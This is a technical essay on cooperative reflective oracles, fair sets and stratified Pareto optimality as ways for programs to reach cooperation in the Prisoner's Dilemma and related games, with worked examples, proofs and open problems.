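A player's fair set has to come from a response rule, so not every set of outcomes qualifies. For each outcome, the rule gives one or more probabilities with which the player would be willing to cooperate, and the fair set contains the outcomes where the player's actual probability is one of these. For F1, the rule is to cooperate with probability min(p, q), which equals p exactly when p ≤ q.

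The rule must also satisfy the requirements of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. In this game they amount to the following:

- The rule always specifies at least one probability.
- If it allows two probabilities, it also allows every probability between them.
- If a series of outcomes approaches some limit, and allowed responses to them approach a limit too, then the limiting response is allowed at the limiting outcome.

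The player must therefore have an acceptable response to whatever the other player does. It can't insist on a payoff of at least 1, for instance, because the best it can get is 0 if the other player defects.

The last two requirements exclude sudden jumps. Suppose player 2 accepts only p = q, while player 1 accepts only defection (p = 0) if q is at least 1/2 and only cooperation (p = 1) if q is smaller. Player 1 has an acceptable response to every q, but no outcome suits both players. At p = q = 0.4, player 1 accepts only p = 1, and at p = q = 0.5 it accepts only p = 0. If player 1 instead accepts every p when q is exactly 1/2, both players accept p = q = 1/2.

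Garrabrant argues that we should expect these requirements to hold for players who learn about each other through something like a reflective oracle. A program that switches from cooperating to defecting at q = 1/2 has to query the oracle about that threshold. When q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may give either answer with any probability, so the program may cooperate with any probability, whether or not the programmer intended it.

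### Why an acceptable outcome always exists

Garrabrant's bargaining procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every player's fair set. For this to work, the fair sets must have at least one outcome in common, and one of the shared outcomes must be Pareto optimal among them. Neither is obvious, but a two-part proof establishes both for any finite number of players.

The first part shows that the players have an acceptable outcome in common:

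1. Combine the players' rules into one. Given an outcome, the combined rule returns every outcome that can be built by taking one allowed response from each player.
2. The combined rule meets Kakutani's requirements because each player's rule does.
3. By Kakutani's theorem, some outcome is among the responses to itself. In that outcome every player's probability is one that its own rule allows, so the outcome lies in every fair set.

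Let F be the set of all such outcomes. The last of the three requirements ensures that F includes its boundary, so every continuous payoff function has a maximum on F.

The second part finds a Pareto optimum in F:

1. Keep only the outcomes in F that give player 1 its highest payoff.
2. Among these, keep only the ones that give player 2 its highest payoff, and continue in the same way if there are more players.
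3. Take any outcome r that is left, and suppose some other outcome in F made nobody worse off than r. It would have to give player 1 at least as much, so it would survive the first step. It would then have to give player 2 at least as much, so it would survive the second. Both players would get exactly what they get in r, so it makes nobody better off. Hence r is Pareto optimal in F.

This construction favours player 1, but Garrabrant uses it only to prove that a Pareto optimum exists. If there are several, the procedure allows an arbitrary choice. A commenter suggested narrowing the choice by asking the players which optima they consider fair, and repeating this until nothing changes. The reply was that the proof no longer works at that stage. Each player can freely change its own probability alone in the original set of outcomes, but such a change usually leads out of the set of Pareto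 optima.

In the matching pair, both players get p when p = q, so (1, 1) is better for both than every other outcome they accept. The procedure therefore selects mutual cooperation. Neither player has to risk even ε, since F1 allows only p = 0 against a defector.

### Copies that each want a little more

The procedure turns a joint problem into an individual one, in which each player specifies what counts as fair to itself. How to do that is "still wide open", according to *cooperative oracles introduction*, which credits Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon with joint work on these ideas. Equal payoffs look natural in a symmetric game, but a designer may be tempted to ask for more.

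In Garrabrant's second example, each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time when the other always cooperates. At p = 0.9 and q = 1, player 1 gets 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and player 2 gets 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. Player 1 will accept less than 1.1 for itself, but then player 2 must get less than 0.8 too. For every unit that player 1 falls below 1.1, player 2 must fall at least 0.1 below 0.8:

0.8 − U2 ≥ 0.1(1.1 − U1)

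Substituting the payoff formulas gives

0.8 − 2p + q ≥ 0.11 − 0.2q + 0.1p

0.69 + 1.2q ≥ 2.1p

p ≤ (0.69 + 1.2q)/2.1

At q = 1 the limit is 0.9, as intended. The penalty is meant to make full cooperation the best choice for player 2, given player 1's limit. The post presents this as a formal version of Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea for how to cooperate, without inviting exploitation, with agents that have different views of fairness.

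Now let player 1 meet its copy, which applies the same limit with p and q exchanged. The outcomes that both accept form a kite with one corner at (0, 0). The opposite corner is where both limits hold exactly and p = q:

2.1p = 0.69 + 1.2p

p = 0.69/0.9 = 23/30

This corner is the only Pareto optimum in the kite. Both copies cooperate with probability 23/30, and each gets about 0.77. Both were aiming for 1.1, and they would have got 1 each if neither had aimed for more than an equal share.

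A larger penalty gives the players more reason to accept each other's terms, but it lowers the payoff to two copies. If player 2's payoff must fall by s for every unit that player 1's falls, the same calculation gives two copies (0.8 − 1.1s)/(1 − s) each. With no penalty, they would get 0.8 each, but a player facing that limit could get 0.8 by always cooperating or by always defecting, so it would have no reason to cooperate. A penalty of one half gives the players a much stronger reason to accept each other's terms, and leaves two copies with 0.5 each. At 8/11 the copies get nothing, and above that the fair set is invalid because the limit on p becomes negative when q is 0.

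Another weakness of Garrabrant's limit is that it allows player 1 to cooperate with probability 0.69/2.1, or about 0.33, against a player that always defects (q = 0). Player 1 would then lose 0.33 and the defector would gain 0.66. The defector's gain is less than the 0.8 available for cooperating, so it has no incentive to defect, but player 1's loss is much larger than NicerBot's ε. Player 1 can avoid this loss by also requiring p ≤ q. Two copies with both limits still reach 23/30, since p = q in that outcome.

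### When greed leaves nothing

Stuart Armstrong had already found a worse case with a different kind of program. His program uses the oracle to estimate each player's probability of cooperating. If a small shift in both players' behaviour would benefit both, it makes its part of the shift with a small probability. Otherwise it does what the oracle predicted. An outcome is stable only if no such shift remains, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that at least one player is certain to cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Armstrong's program would therefore have to cooperate and get a payoff of −1.

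To prevent this, Armstrong gave the program an allowable region, which works much like a fair set. If the predicted outcome lies outside the region, the program defects. In the mildest version, the region contains every outcome that gives the player at least as much as mutual defection does. Two such programs avoid mutual defection and reach an outcome in which at least one of them cooperates for certain.

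If a program raises its minimum to try to get more, say from 0 to 0.5, two copies of it can still cooperate, but mutual defection also becomes stable. If the oracle predicts that both copies defect, the predicted payoff of 0 is below the minimum, so both defect. Garrabrant's requirements exclude this kind of demand because no response to a defector satisfies it.

Armstrong's greediest program insists on a larger share of whatever the two players gain. It can do well against some opponents, but two copies of it end in mutual defection. For an example in our game, suppose each player refuses any outcome in which the other gets more than half as much as it does. For player 1 this means

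2p − q ≤ (2q − p)/2

p ≤ 0.8q

Against a player that always cooperates, this program may cooperate with probability 0.8, which gives it 1.2 and its opponent 0.6. Its copy requires q ≤ 0.8p. Together the two limits give p ≤ 0.8q ≤ 0.64p, so p = q = 0. Mutual defection is the only outcome that both copies accept, so the bargaining procedure must select it. This fair set meets all of Kakutani's requirements, so the theorem guarantees an outcome that both copies accept, but not necessarily a good one.

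| Player 1's limit | Most it cooperates with a full cooperator | Outcome against its copy | Payoff to each copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p ≤ q | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| p ≤ (0.69 + 1.2q)/2.1 | 0.9 | (23/30, 23/30) | 0.77 |
| p ≤ 0.8q | 0.8 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The demands in the last two rows look similar when the other player always cooperates, but they have very different results because they diverge when the other player cooperates less. In the second row, the limit is above q when q is below 23/30, so each copy can match the other. In the last row, the limit stays below q all the way down to 0, so each copy must cooperate less than the other until neither cooperates at all. Even a limit of p ≤ 0.99q would lead two copies to never cooperate.

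Armstrong concluded that a program that does better against some opponents generally does worse against others. In the comments on *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining*, he called fair sets "a proper version" of what he had been trying to do. A designer who knew the program would meet only its copy would choose the limit in the first row. Designers are tempted to ask for more because the program might meet an opponent that gives way.

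Greedy programs could also keep their demands and add a way to recover when the demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate. Such a program first works out what would happen if both players followed their default programs. If the result is wasteful and both players' renegotiation rules replace it with the same better outcome, each program plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise each follows its default.

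In their example, two AI assistants choose a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, the third is worth 1 to each, and failing to agree is worth 0 to both. If each assistant insists on its own side's favourite slot, the meeting never happens. Renegotiation can move them to the third slot without either giving way to the other's demand.

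Two copies of the greediest program could use the same device. If their shared source code includes a rule that replaces mutual defection with mutual cooperation, their rules will match, and each copy gets a payoff of 1. A program that always defects has no such rule, so the copies would still defect against it.

It is less clear whether a greedy designer would include the rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what the players believe, each player is at least as well off being willing to renegotiate up to a floor, which is the lowest payoff that player gets in any Pareto optimal outcome. In the meeting example the floor is 1, which is better than no meeting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating while the other player defects is Pareto optimal, so the floor is −1. That is worse than mutual defection, so the theorem gives the designer no reason to accept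 an equal split.

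## The cooperative oracle: selecting the best outcome the programs allow

Garrabrant's bargaining procedure picks the best of the outcomes that all the players accept, but two programs that play a single round have nobody to run it. A cooperative oracle makes the selection instead. It is a reflective oracle that we choose so that the players reach an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those their programs allow.

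The introduction to Garrabrant's series of posts *Cooperative Oracles* puts two limits on the choice. Every program must still follow its source code, and the oracle must still give true answers about every program. We can therefore choose only among fixed points.

This choice gives the oracle no power that other reflective oracles lack. Wyeth and colleagues describe an ordinary reflective oracle as one that "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for players who form beliefs about each other. A cooperative oracle must also meet a condition on payoffs.

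To state that condition, we have to attach a payoff to each program, so a player consists of two programs. One outputs the move, and the other outputs 1 with a probability equal to the player's payoff, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In our game, player 1's payoff program outputs 1 with probability (U1 + 1)/3, and it can consult the oracle about both players' moves.

### When the choice of oracle matters

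The table shows what a cooperative oracle does for several pairs of programs.

| Programs | Fixed points (p, q) | Outcome with a cooperative oracle | Payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two matching programs | Every pair with p = q | (1, 1) | 1, 1 |
| Two NicerBots | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1, 1 |
| Matching program and one that always cooperates | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1, 1 |
| Matching program and best-response program | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0 |
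| Two best-response programs | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0 |

The choice of oracle matters only in the first row, where a cooperative oracle makes two copies of the matching program cooperate for certain. Two copies of the best-response program still defect, because mutual defection is the only outcome their code allows.

A cooperative oracle can also help best-response programs in other games. When two of them choose which side of the road to drive on, it rules out the fixed point where each picks a side at random, because both do better by driving on the same side. Which side they choose depends on the cooperative oracle, but they choose the same side because they share one oracle.

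### The jailer

Plain Pareto optimality is not enough to define a cooperative oracle. Suppose a jailer watches the two prisoners, has no move to make, and wants them to do as badly as possible:

U3 = −U1 − U2 = −(p + q)

The three payoffs always add up to 0, so any change that raises one lowers another. For two matching programs, every outcome with p = q is therefore Pareto optimal, including mutual defection. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises each prisoner's payoff from 0 to 1, but it lowers the jailer's from 0 to −2.

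Leaving the jailer out of the game doesn't solve this, because a reflective oracle answers questions about all programs at once, so a condition on the oracle has to cover all of them. *Cooperative Oracles* points out that for every program with a utility function, there is another with the negative of that function. If we counted every program's preferences, every reflective oracle would be Pareto optimal, so requiring Pareto optimality would exclude none of them.

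### Who depends on whom

The third post of *Cooperative Oracles* deals with the jailer by ignoring the preferences of onlookers. Each player has a list of the players it depends on, and only their moves may affect its payoff or its view of which outcomes are fair.

When the players are programs, we can tell from their code which players each one depends on. Player A depends on player B if A's move program or payoff program may query the oracle about B. A also depends on itself, and if A depends on B and B depends on C, then A depends on C. The two prisoners depend on each other. The jailer depends on both prisoners, because its payoff program must query the oracle about their moves, but neither prisoner depends on the jailer.

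A change from one outcome to another is a stratified Pareto improvement for player A if it meets three conditions:

1. A gets a higher payoff.
2. Nobody that A depends on gets a lower payoff.
3. Every player that does not depend on A makes the same move as before, with the same probability.

An outcome is stratified Pareto optimal if no player has a stratified Pareto improvement available. We can check the definition on the jailer's game:

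- A change from (0.3, 0.3) to (1, 1) raises prisoner 1's payoff from 0.3 to 1. Prisoner 1 depends only on the two prisoners, and prisoner 2 gains as well. All three players depend on prisoner 1, so condition 3 doesn't hold anyone's move fixed. The change is an improvement for prisoner 1, even though the jailer's payoff falls from −0.6 to −2.
- A change from (1, 1) to (0, 0) raises the jailer's payoff from −2 to 0. But the jailer depends on the prisoners, who each lose 1, so the change fails condition 2. It also fails condition 3, because neither prisoner depends on the jailer and both change their moves.

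The same reasoning applies to every shared probability below 1, so mutual cooperation is the only stratified Pareto optimal outcome for two matching programs.

Condition 3 is included because all the games share one oracle. Without this condition, switching to an oracle that helped two players in one game could count as an improvement even if it made the players in an unrelated game worse off. A 2018 version of the definition compares oracles instead of outcomes, and it holds the unrelated players' payoffs fixed rather than their moves.

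### Getting the direction right

Garrabrant's post ranks A below B when B depends on A, so the prisoners rank below the jailer. The 2018 version uses the same symbol, but its formula reverses the order, ranking A below B when A depends on B, which puts the jailer at the bottom. That version's explanation in words and the conditions that follow make sense only with Garrabrant's ranking.

Taken literally, the 2018 formula would let the jailer decide the outcome. Condition 2 would protect the jailer whenever a prisoner gained, so no increase in cooperation could count as an improvement. For a change that helped the jailer, condition 2 would protect only the jailer, and condition 3 would leave the prisoners free to change. So moving from mutual cooperation to mutual defection would count as an improvement, and mutual defection would be the only stratified Pareto optimum.

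A reader objected that the 2018 definition makes improvements rarer, when it ought to make them more common. Condition 2 requires that some players don't lose, and condition 3 requires that others are unaffected. The reader argued that together they ensure nobody loses, so every stratified improvement is also an ordinary Pareto improvement. If so, the definition can't rule out any outcome that ordinary Pareto optimality allows.

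This is right about the prisoners' gains if we use the reversed formula. Under the ranking that the definition needs, condition 2 leaves out the jailer because the prisoners don't depend on the jailer, and condition 3 does so because the jailer depends on the prisoners. The jailer's losses therefore don't count against a change that helps a prisoner.

The objection is still partly correct, since not every ordinary Pareto improvement is a stratified one. A change that helps both the prisoners and the players of some unrelated game fails condition 3. But we can split it into two changes, one for each game, and each is then a stratified Pareto improvement.

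### Settling self-contained groups first

With finitely many players, a stratified Pareto optimum always exists. Garrabrant's proof builds one in layers, from the bottom of the ranking up:

1. Find a group of players who all depend on one another and on nobody outside the group. To find one, start with any player and keep moving to players that it depends on, until every further step leads back to players already visited.
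2. Among the outcomes that everyone in the group accepts, choose a Pareto optimal one. This is possible because the group's payoffs and fair sets involve nobody else, so the earlier proof about fair sets applies to the group on its own.
3. Fix the moves of these players, treat them as part of the rules of the game, and repeat the process with the players who are left.

In the jailer's game, the two prisoners form the first group and settle on mutual cooperation. The jailer comes next and has nothing to choose. If the jailer had a choice that didn't affect the prisoners, such as what to write in a logbook, the procedure would select the option best for the jailer, given that both prisoners cooperate.

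The result is stratified Pareto optimal. Suppose some change were an improvement for player A. The players in earlier groups don't depend on A, so by condition 3 their moves stay the same. A depends on everyone in its own group, so by condition 2 none of them loses, and by condition 1 A gains. The change would be an ordinary Pareto improvement for A's group, with all earlier moves held fixed. But step 2 chose an outcome for that group with no such improvement, so no such change exists.

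### A chain with no first player

Because an oracle has to deal with infinitely many programs, the procedure may have nowhere to start. *Cooperative Oracles* gives an example with one player for every integer. Player i outputs 1 with probability rᵢ, which is also its payoff. It accepts only rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁/2 if rᵢ₋₁ is positive, but accepts any rᵢ if rᵢ₋₁ is 0.

Each player depends on the one before it, and the chain goes back forever. Everyone accepts an outcome exactly when either all the probabilities are 0, or there is a first player with a positive probability and each later player has half the probability of the one before. In the second case there must be a first positive player, because the probabilities double with each step back and can't go above 1.

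None of these outcomes is stratified Pareto optimal. Suppose player 5 is the first with a positive probability:

| | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 | Player 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| After | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The change is an improvement for player 4, whose payoff rises from 0 to 1. Players 5 and 6 lose, but they are only onlookers from player 4's point of view, and the payoffs of everyone before player 4 stay the same. Player 3 can then improve on the new outcome in the same way, then player 2, and so on forever. If all the probabilities are 0, any player can start the process.

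Garrabrant therefore weakens the requirement. An outcome is almost stratified Pareto optimal for a player if it is the limit of a sequence of outcomes that are stratified Pareto optimal for that player. "Limit" here means that each player's probability, taken separately, approaches its value in the limit.

The chain has a sequence of outcomes in which the first positive player is player −1, then player −2, then player −3, and so on, and that player's probability is always 1. Player 5 can't improve on any of these outcomes, because condition 3 fixes player 4's probability, which fixes player 5's. Player 5's probability is 1/64 in the first outcome, 1/128 in the second and 1/256 in the third, and it approaches 0. The same is true for every other player, so the outcome where everyone has probability 0 is almost stratified Pareto optimal for all of them.

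The definition adds limits to each player's set of optimal outcomes separately, then looks for an outcome that all the resulting sets share. The order matters because no outcome is optimal for every player. A reader objected that adding limits can't help, since an empty set has no limits, but this applies only if we look for a shared outcome before adding limits.

Accepting an outcome in which everyone gets 0 and any player could get 1 may still seem odd, but Garrabrant defends it by appealing to continuity. Players with a reflective oracle have roughly continuous access to what the others do, so they can't reliably distinguish a probability of 0 from a very small positive one. On this view, an improvement should disqualify an outcome only if it is also available at all nearby outcomes. In the chain, the improvement isn't available at all of them, because player 5 has no improvement left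 once the players before it have tiny positive probabilities. I find this reasonable as a limit on what an oracle could guarantee, but it means an "almost optimal" outcome can be very far from good.

### Weak and strong cooperative oracles

With the weaker requirement, an acceptable outcome exists for any number of players. The proof uses the compactness of the space of outcomes. In a compact space, if every finite group of sets from a collection of closed sets has a member in common, then the whole collection does too. For any finite set of players, a layered construction like the one above produces an outcome that is stratified Pareto optimal for each of them, so their sets of almost optimal outcomes have an outcome in common. By compactness, some outcome is therefore almost stratified Pareto optimal for every player.

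A 2018 theorem extends this result from outcomes to reflective oracles. It establishes that there is at least one weak cooperative oracle, meaning a reflective oracle that is almost stratified Pareto optimal for every player. The players here are all possible pairs of a move program and a payoff program.

A strong cooperative oracle must also be exactly, not just almost, stratified Pareto optimal for players whose dependencies end. These players belong to finite groups whose members consult only one another and players in other such groups. The two prisoners form one such group, and the jailer forms another. The chain contains no such group, because each player depends, directly or indirectly, on infinitely many others. The theorem also guarantees that strong cooperative oracles exist. The proof first restricts the reflective oracles to those that are optimal for all the groups whose dependencies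 end, then applies the compactness argument to those that remain.

### From an outcome to an oracle

The last theorem proves that cooperative oracles exist, but not which outcomes they can produce in a particular game. We found the outcome (1, 1) for two matching programs by solving p = q, an equation in probabilities. We also need to know that the players reach this outcome under some oracle that is truthful about every other program too.

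A second theorem from 2018 makes this connection. Suppose that a game meets all of these conditions:

- There are finitely many players, and each has finitely many possible moves.
- The players can consult the oracle about one another and about nobody else.
- Every program reaches a move with probability 1, provided it can consult the oracle about the other players.
- Every program responds continuously, so a small change in the players' move probabilities never makes its own probabilities jump.

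Then for every fixed point of the programs, some reflective oracle makes the players reach it. If the fixed point is Pareto optimal among the fixed points, some strong cooperative oracle does too.

Two matching programs meet all four conditions. Each has two moves and queries the oracle only about the other, the search with coin flips ends with probability 1, and the response p = q is continuous. The theorem therefore guarantees a strong cooperative oracle with which both copies cooperate.

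Best-response programs fail the last condition, continuity, because in games such as Matching Pennies they switch abruptly from one move to the other. But Fallenstein and colleagues showed that each of their Nash equilibria still arises from some reflective oracle, so continuity isn't always necessary. The difficulty is finding a weaker condition that covers both cases.

The natural candidate is the requirement from Kakutani's theorem, which allows a program to have several possible responses as long as it also allows every mixture of them. An example with three moves shows why this doesn't work. Player A flips a fair coin. Player B runs this program:

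```
if the oracle answers 1 to (A, 1/2):
    if the oracle answers 1 to (A, 1/2): play move 1
    else: play move 2
else: play move 3
```

A outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so a reflective oracle may return 1 for this question with any probability s. The two calls are independent, so B plays move 1 with probability s², move 2 with probability s(1 − s), and move 3 with probability 1 − s. The table compares two oracles with an equal mixture of the responses they produce.

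| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle with s = 1/2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Oracle with s = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal mixture of the two rows above | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Oracle with s² = 0.625 | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

No oracle produces the mixture. For B to play move 1 with probability 62.5%, s must be about 0.79, which makes the other two probabilities wrong. If we assumed that B could respond with any mixture, we might find fixed points that no reflective oracle can produce.

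A similar problem can arise with only two moves. Suppose both prisoners cooperate exactly when the oracle answers 1 to the same question about player A's coin. Either prisoner, considered alone, could cooperate with any probability, so a calculation that treats their responses separately allows p = 1 and q = 0. But each oracle answers 1 to this question with a fixed probability, so p and q are always equal.

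A best-response program that plays Matching Pennies against a coin-flipper chooses a move, even though it has no reason to prefer either one. We care about programs like this, so we can't explain a program's several possible responses by supposing that it sometimes never halts, which would leave the oracle free to report a range of probabilities.

### Small influences and idle questions

Under the definition of dependency, one player depends on another if the other's move affects its payoff at all, however slightly. A commenter on *Cooperative Oracles* showed that this can remove the guarantee of cooperation. Suppose the jailer must choose one prisoner to give an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units of payoff. Each prisoner's payoff now varies slightly with the jailer's move, so the prisoners depend on the jailer, and all three players form a single group. Their payoffs still add up to 0, so every outcome with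 p = q is stratified Pareto optimal again, and cooperation is no longer guaranteed. Garrabrant agreed and replied that the group behind the series had not worked out how to deal with the problem.

Another commenter suggested measuring how much one player depends on another by the largest change that the second player's move can make to the first player's payoff. By this measure, each prisoner depends on the other to degree 2 and on the jailer to degree 10⁻¹⁰. This ranks the players correctly, but a definition based on it would still need a cutoff, and an onlooker just above the cutoff would cause the same problem. The measure is also based only on payoffs, while the matching program depends on the other player in choosing its move.

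A third suggestion was to require that no group of players can raise all their payoffs by acting together, whatever everyone else does. This resembles the core, a standard idea in coalition theory. It gives the right answer here. From (0.3, 0.3), the two prisoners can switch to full cooperation and gain about 0.7 each, regardless of what the jailer does with the bribe. Mutual cooperation meets the requirement, because a prisoner who defects alone is guaranteed only 0 plus, at most, the bribe. But the suggestion would need some adjustment for programs, which can't freely change their moves together because they can only go from one fixed point to another.

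A program also counts as depending on whatever it asks the oracle about, even if the answer doesn't affect its behaviour. The introduction to *Cooperative Oracles* calls this notion of dependency "clunky" and "syntactic". If prisoner 1's program asks the oracle about the jailer and ignores the answer, it behaves exactly as before, but the jailer now belongs to the prisoners' group and the jailer's hostile preferences count.

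A program can sometimes remove a dependency by running the other player's code instead of querying the oracle about it. This works when the other player makes no queries of its own, but if the players all depend on one another, it brings back the endless chain of simulations. So we can't avoid the problem by having programs make fewer queries. Garrabrant mentions definitions based on the function a program computes instead of its text, but considers a good one hard to find.

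The evidence for the theorems is also weaker than for ordinary reflective oracles. Garrabrant planned one post with the definition and existence proof and another on other notions of dependency, but stopped because a coauthor was turning the series into a formal paper. When a reader later asked about the paper, Garrabrant pointed to the 2018 work by a forum member called Diffractor, which sketches the proof that cooperative oracles exist but leaves out the full proofs, including the one that connects outcomes to oracles. The result for finitely many players is better supported, since its proof is short and complete. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for finding a Pareto optimal outcome without an oracle, but a reader found a flaw in it.

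### Choices that remain open

Even a strong cooperative oracle may leave the outcome undecided. In an example from *Cooperative Oracles*, player 2 always cooperates, and player 1 accepts every outcome with p ≤ q. Since q is 1, player 1 accepts any p at all. The payoffs are

U1 = 2 − p

U2 = 2p − 1

Raising one player's payoff lowers the other's, so every value of p is Pareto optimal. Some cooperative oracles give both players 1, while others give player 1 2 and player 2 −1. The matching program avoids such unequal outcomes because it accepts only p = q.

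In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) considers this kind of freedom dangerous in a real predictor. Suppose a founder asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, they hold back, and if it announces 0.9, they invest, so either answer would be correct. Any rule for choosing between these answers is, in Heitzig's words, "a lever it could learn to pull". Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report the smallest set of probabilities that stays correct whichever part of it the reader acts on.

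Heitzig is concerned that AI systems might come to favour some outcomes, such as worlds that are easier to predict. A cooperative oracle is a mathematical idealisation with a public rule for choosing, but when several optima remain, the rule is incomplete and somebody or something has to choose among them. Heitzig's remedy would not help two matching programs, because they need a single probability to copy. If the oracle told each program only that the other's probability lay between 0 and 1, they would need another rule to turn that range into a move, and that rule would determine whether they cooperated.

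It is also an open question which programs should consult a cooperative oracle. The 2018 work divides the task of formalising functional decision theory, for players with unlimited computing power, into finding an oracle that leads to a Pareto optimal fixed point and finding a decision rule that gives the players good fixed points to begin with. Cooperative oracles address only the first part. The matching program works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its author had to design it for that game.

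The game of Chicken shows how specific such designs can be. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Swerving always pays 2. Going straight pays 3 if the other driver swerves and 0 if they crash. If both go straight with the same probability s, each expects

2(1 − s) + 3s(1 − s) = 2 + s − 3s²

Each driver's expected payoff is highest at s = 1/6, where it is 25/12, or about 2.08. Two best-response programs can reach an equilibrium in which each goes straight with probability 1/3, which gives each driver only 2.

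To get the higher payoff, a programmer can write a program that goes straight with the same probability as the other driver, unless that probability is below 1/6, in which case it always goes straight. When two copies play each other, any shared probability of at least 1/6 is consistent with their code, and a cooperative oracle selects 1/6. Against a best-response program, a cooperative oracle makes this program go straight and the other swerve, for payoffs of 3 and 2 respectively. The programmer has to calculate 1/6 from the game's payoffs and write it into the code. Best-response programs need no such tailoring, because the instruction to maximise one's payoff against the other's move applies to every game. Nobody has found an equally general instruction that makes good use of a cooperative oracle.

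## What the players must share, and whether it can be computed

A cooperative oracle makes two matching programs cooperate if both consult it. Suppose instead that each player has its own reflective oracle and both submit the matching program with identical source text. Two matching programs always cooperate with player 1's oracle and always defect with player 2's.

The two players' programs are exact copies, but they use different oracles. Player 1's program asks its oracle how likely player 2's program is to cooperate. The answers imply a probability of 1, so player 1 cooperates. Player 2's program asks its own oracle the same questions, but those answers imply a probability of 0, so player 2 defects. Player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 2.

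Neither oracle has given a false answer. Under Fallenstein and colleagues' definition, a reflective oracle has to be truthful only about programs that consult it. Player 1's oracle correctly reports what the matching program does when consulting that oracle, but player 1's opponent consults a different one. The matching program is safe from exploitation only when p = q, and here p is 1 and q is 0.

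Separate oracles cause problems only for programs whose behaviour depends on which oracle they use. Two NicerBots cooperate under every reflective oracle, so each player's oracle predicts cooperation and both cooperate. Two matching programs would also cooperate with different oracles if both oracles were cooperative, because every cooperative oracle selects mutual cooperation for them.

The players could keep separate oracles if each oracle were truthful about programs that consult the other. Wyeth and colleagues consider this for players with different sets of moves, where one oracle per set would be natural. The oracles would have to give consistent answers about each other, so Wyeth and colleagues build a single oracle that handles all the sets. In our game, a consistent pair of oracles would again force p = q. Two matching programs therefore need to share a fixed point, and consulting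 one oracle is a simple way to do so.

### A movie or a board game

Two cooperative oracles can disagree when a game has more than one good outcome. Suppose player 1 would rather go to a movie and player 2 would rather stay home and play a board game, but both would rather be together than apart. Either player would still get something out of seeing the movie alone.

| | Player 2 goes to the movie | Player 2 stays at home |
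| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 goes to the movie | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1 stays at home | 0, 1 | 2, 3 |

Each player's program does whatever the other is more likely to do, switching rapidly but continuously between the two activities when the other's probability of choosing each is near 50%. The fixed points are both going to the movie, both staying at home, and both choosing at random with equal probability. Random choice gives each player only 1.5 on average, so a cooperative oracle rules it out, as in the driving game. Players who share such an oracle therefore choose the same activity.

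But some cooperative oracles select the movie and others select the board game. If the two players consult oracles that select different activities, one ends up alone at the movie and gets 1, and the other is alone at home and gets 0, so both do worse than if they had chosen at random.

The players therefore need the same selection, and agreeing that their oracles should be cooperative doesn't ensure this. They have opposite preferences about which selection to use, so even if the designers could choose the oracle, they would have to bargain over it.

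### A shared coin is not enough

The players could decide whether to go to the movie with a much simpler shared resource, such as a coin flip that both can see. Both go on heads and stay home on tails, and each gets 2.5 on average. Neither wants to depart from the plan after seeing the coin, because they would end up alone.

This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, which the economist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device draws possibly correlated recommendations, one for each player, and sends each player only its own. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, given what its own recommendation reveals about the others.

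In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, because defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher whatever the other player does. Even if a device always recommends the same move to both players, player 1 gains by disobeying a recommendation to cooperate. Player 1 can infer player 2's move from the recommendation, but disobeying it doesn't change that move.

The forum post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* builds this kind of correlation into the oracle. An entire oracle is drawn at random from a distribution, and a program's question is about that distribution, conditional on the answer the program receives. When best-response programs consult such an oracle, the possible outcomes are exactly the correlated equilibria of their game, so the programs still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

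These distributions are easier to work with than ordinary reflective oracles because a mixture of two valid distributions is also valid. Mixing ordinary reflective oracles can produce an invalid one. For example, the conformist can output 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, but not 1/4. Correlated equilibria are also easier to find, because an algorithm can approximate one in polynomial time. This means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. The post conjectures that its oracles can also be approximated in polynomial time when they handle a finite set of questions.

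### Shared random numbers for programs that simulate

Shared randomness is more useful to programs that can run each other's code. Two copies of ε-grounded FairBot cooperate without it, but with three or more players the simulations may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting every program read the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then does the following:

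1. Count the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, make an opening move, such as cooperating.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program, including its own, with the first number removed from the sequence. Do the same with the first two numbers removed, and so on up to the first T.
4. Treat the results as the history of a repeated game with T rounds so far, and choose a move in response.

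Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Then T is 3. For the simulated programs, removing the first number lowers T to 2, removing the first two lowers it to 1, and removing the first three lowers it to 0. Every simulation has a lower T than the program that started it, so the process must end.

The number of simulations can still be very large. With three players and T = 10, there are 4¹⁰ − 1, or about a million. But only 30 are different, one for each player in each round, so the programs can store the results and reuse them. The average running time, which is infinite for small ε without this reuse, then becomes finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided that choosing a move from the history is quick.

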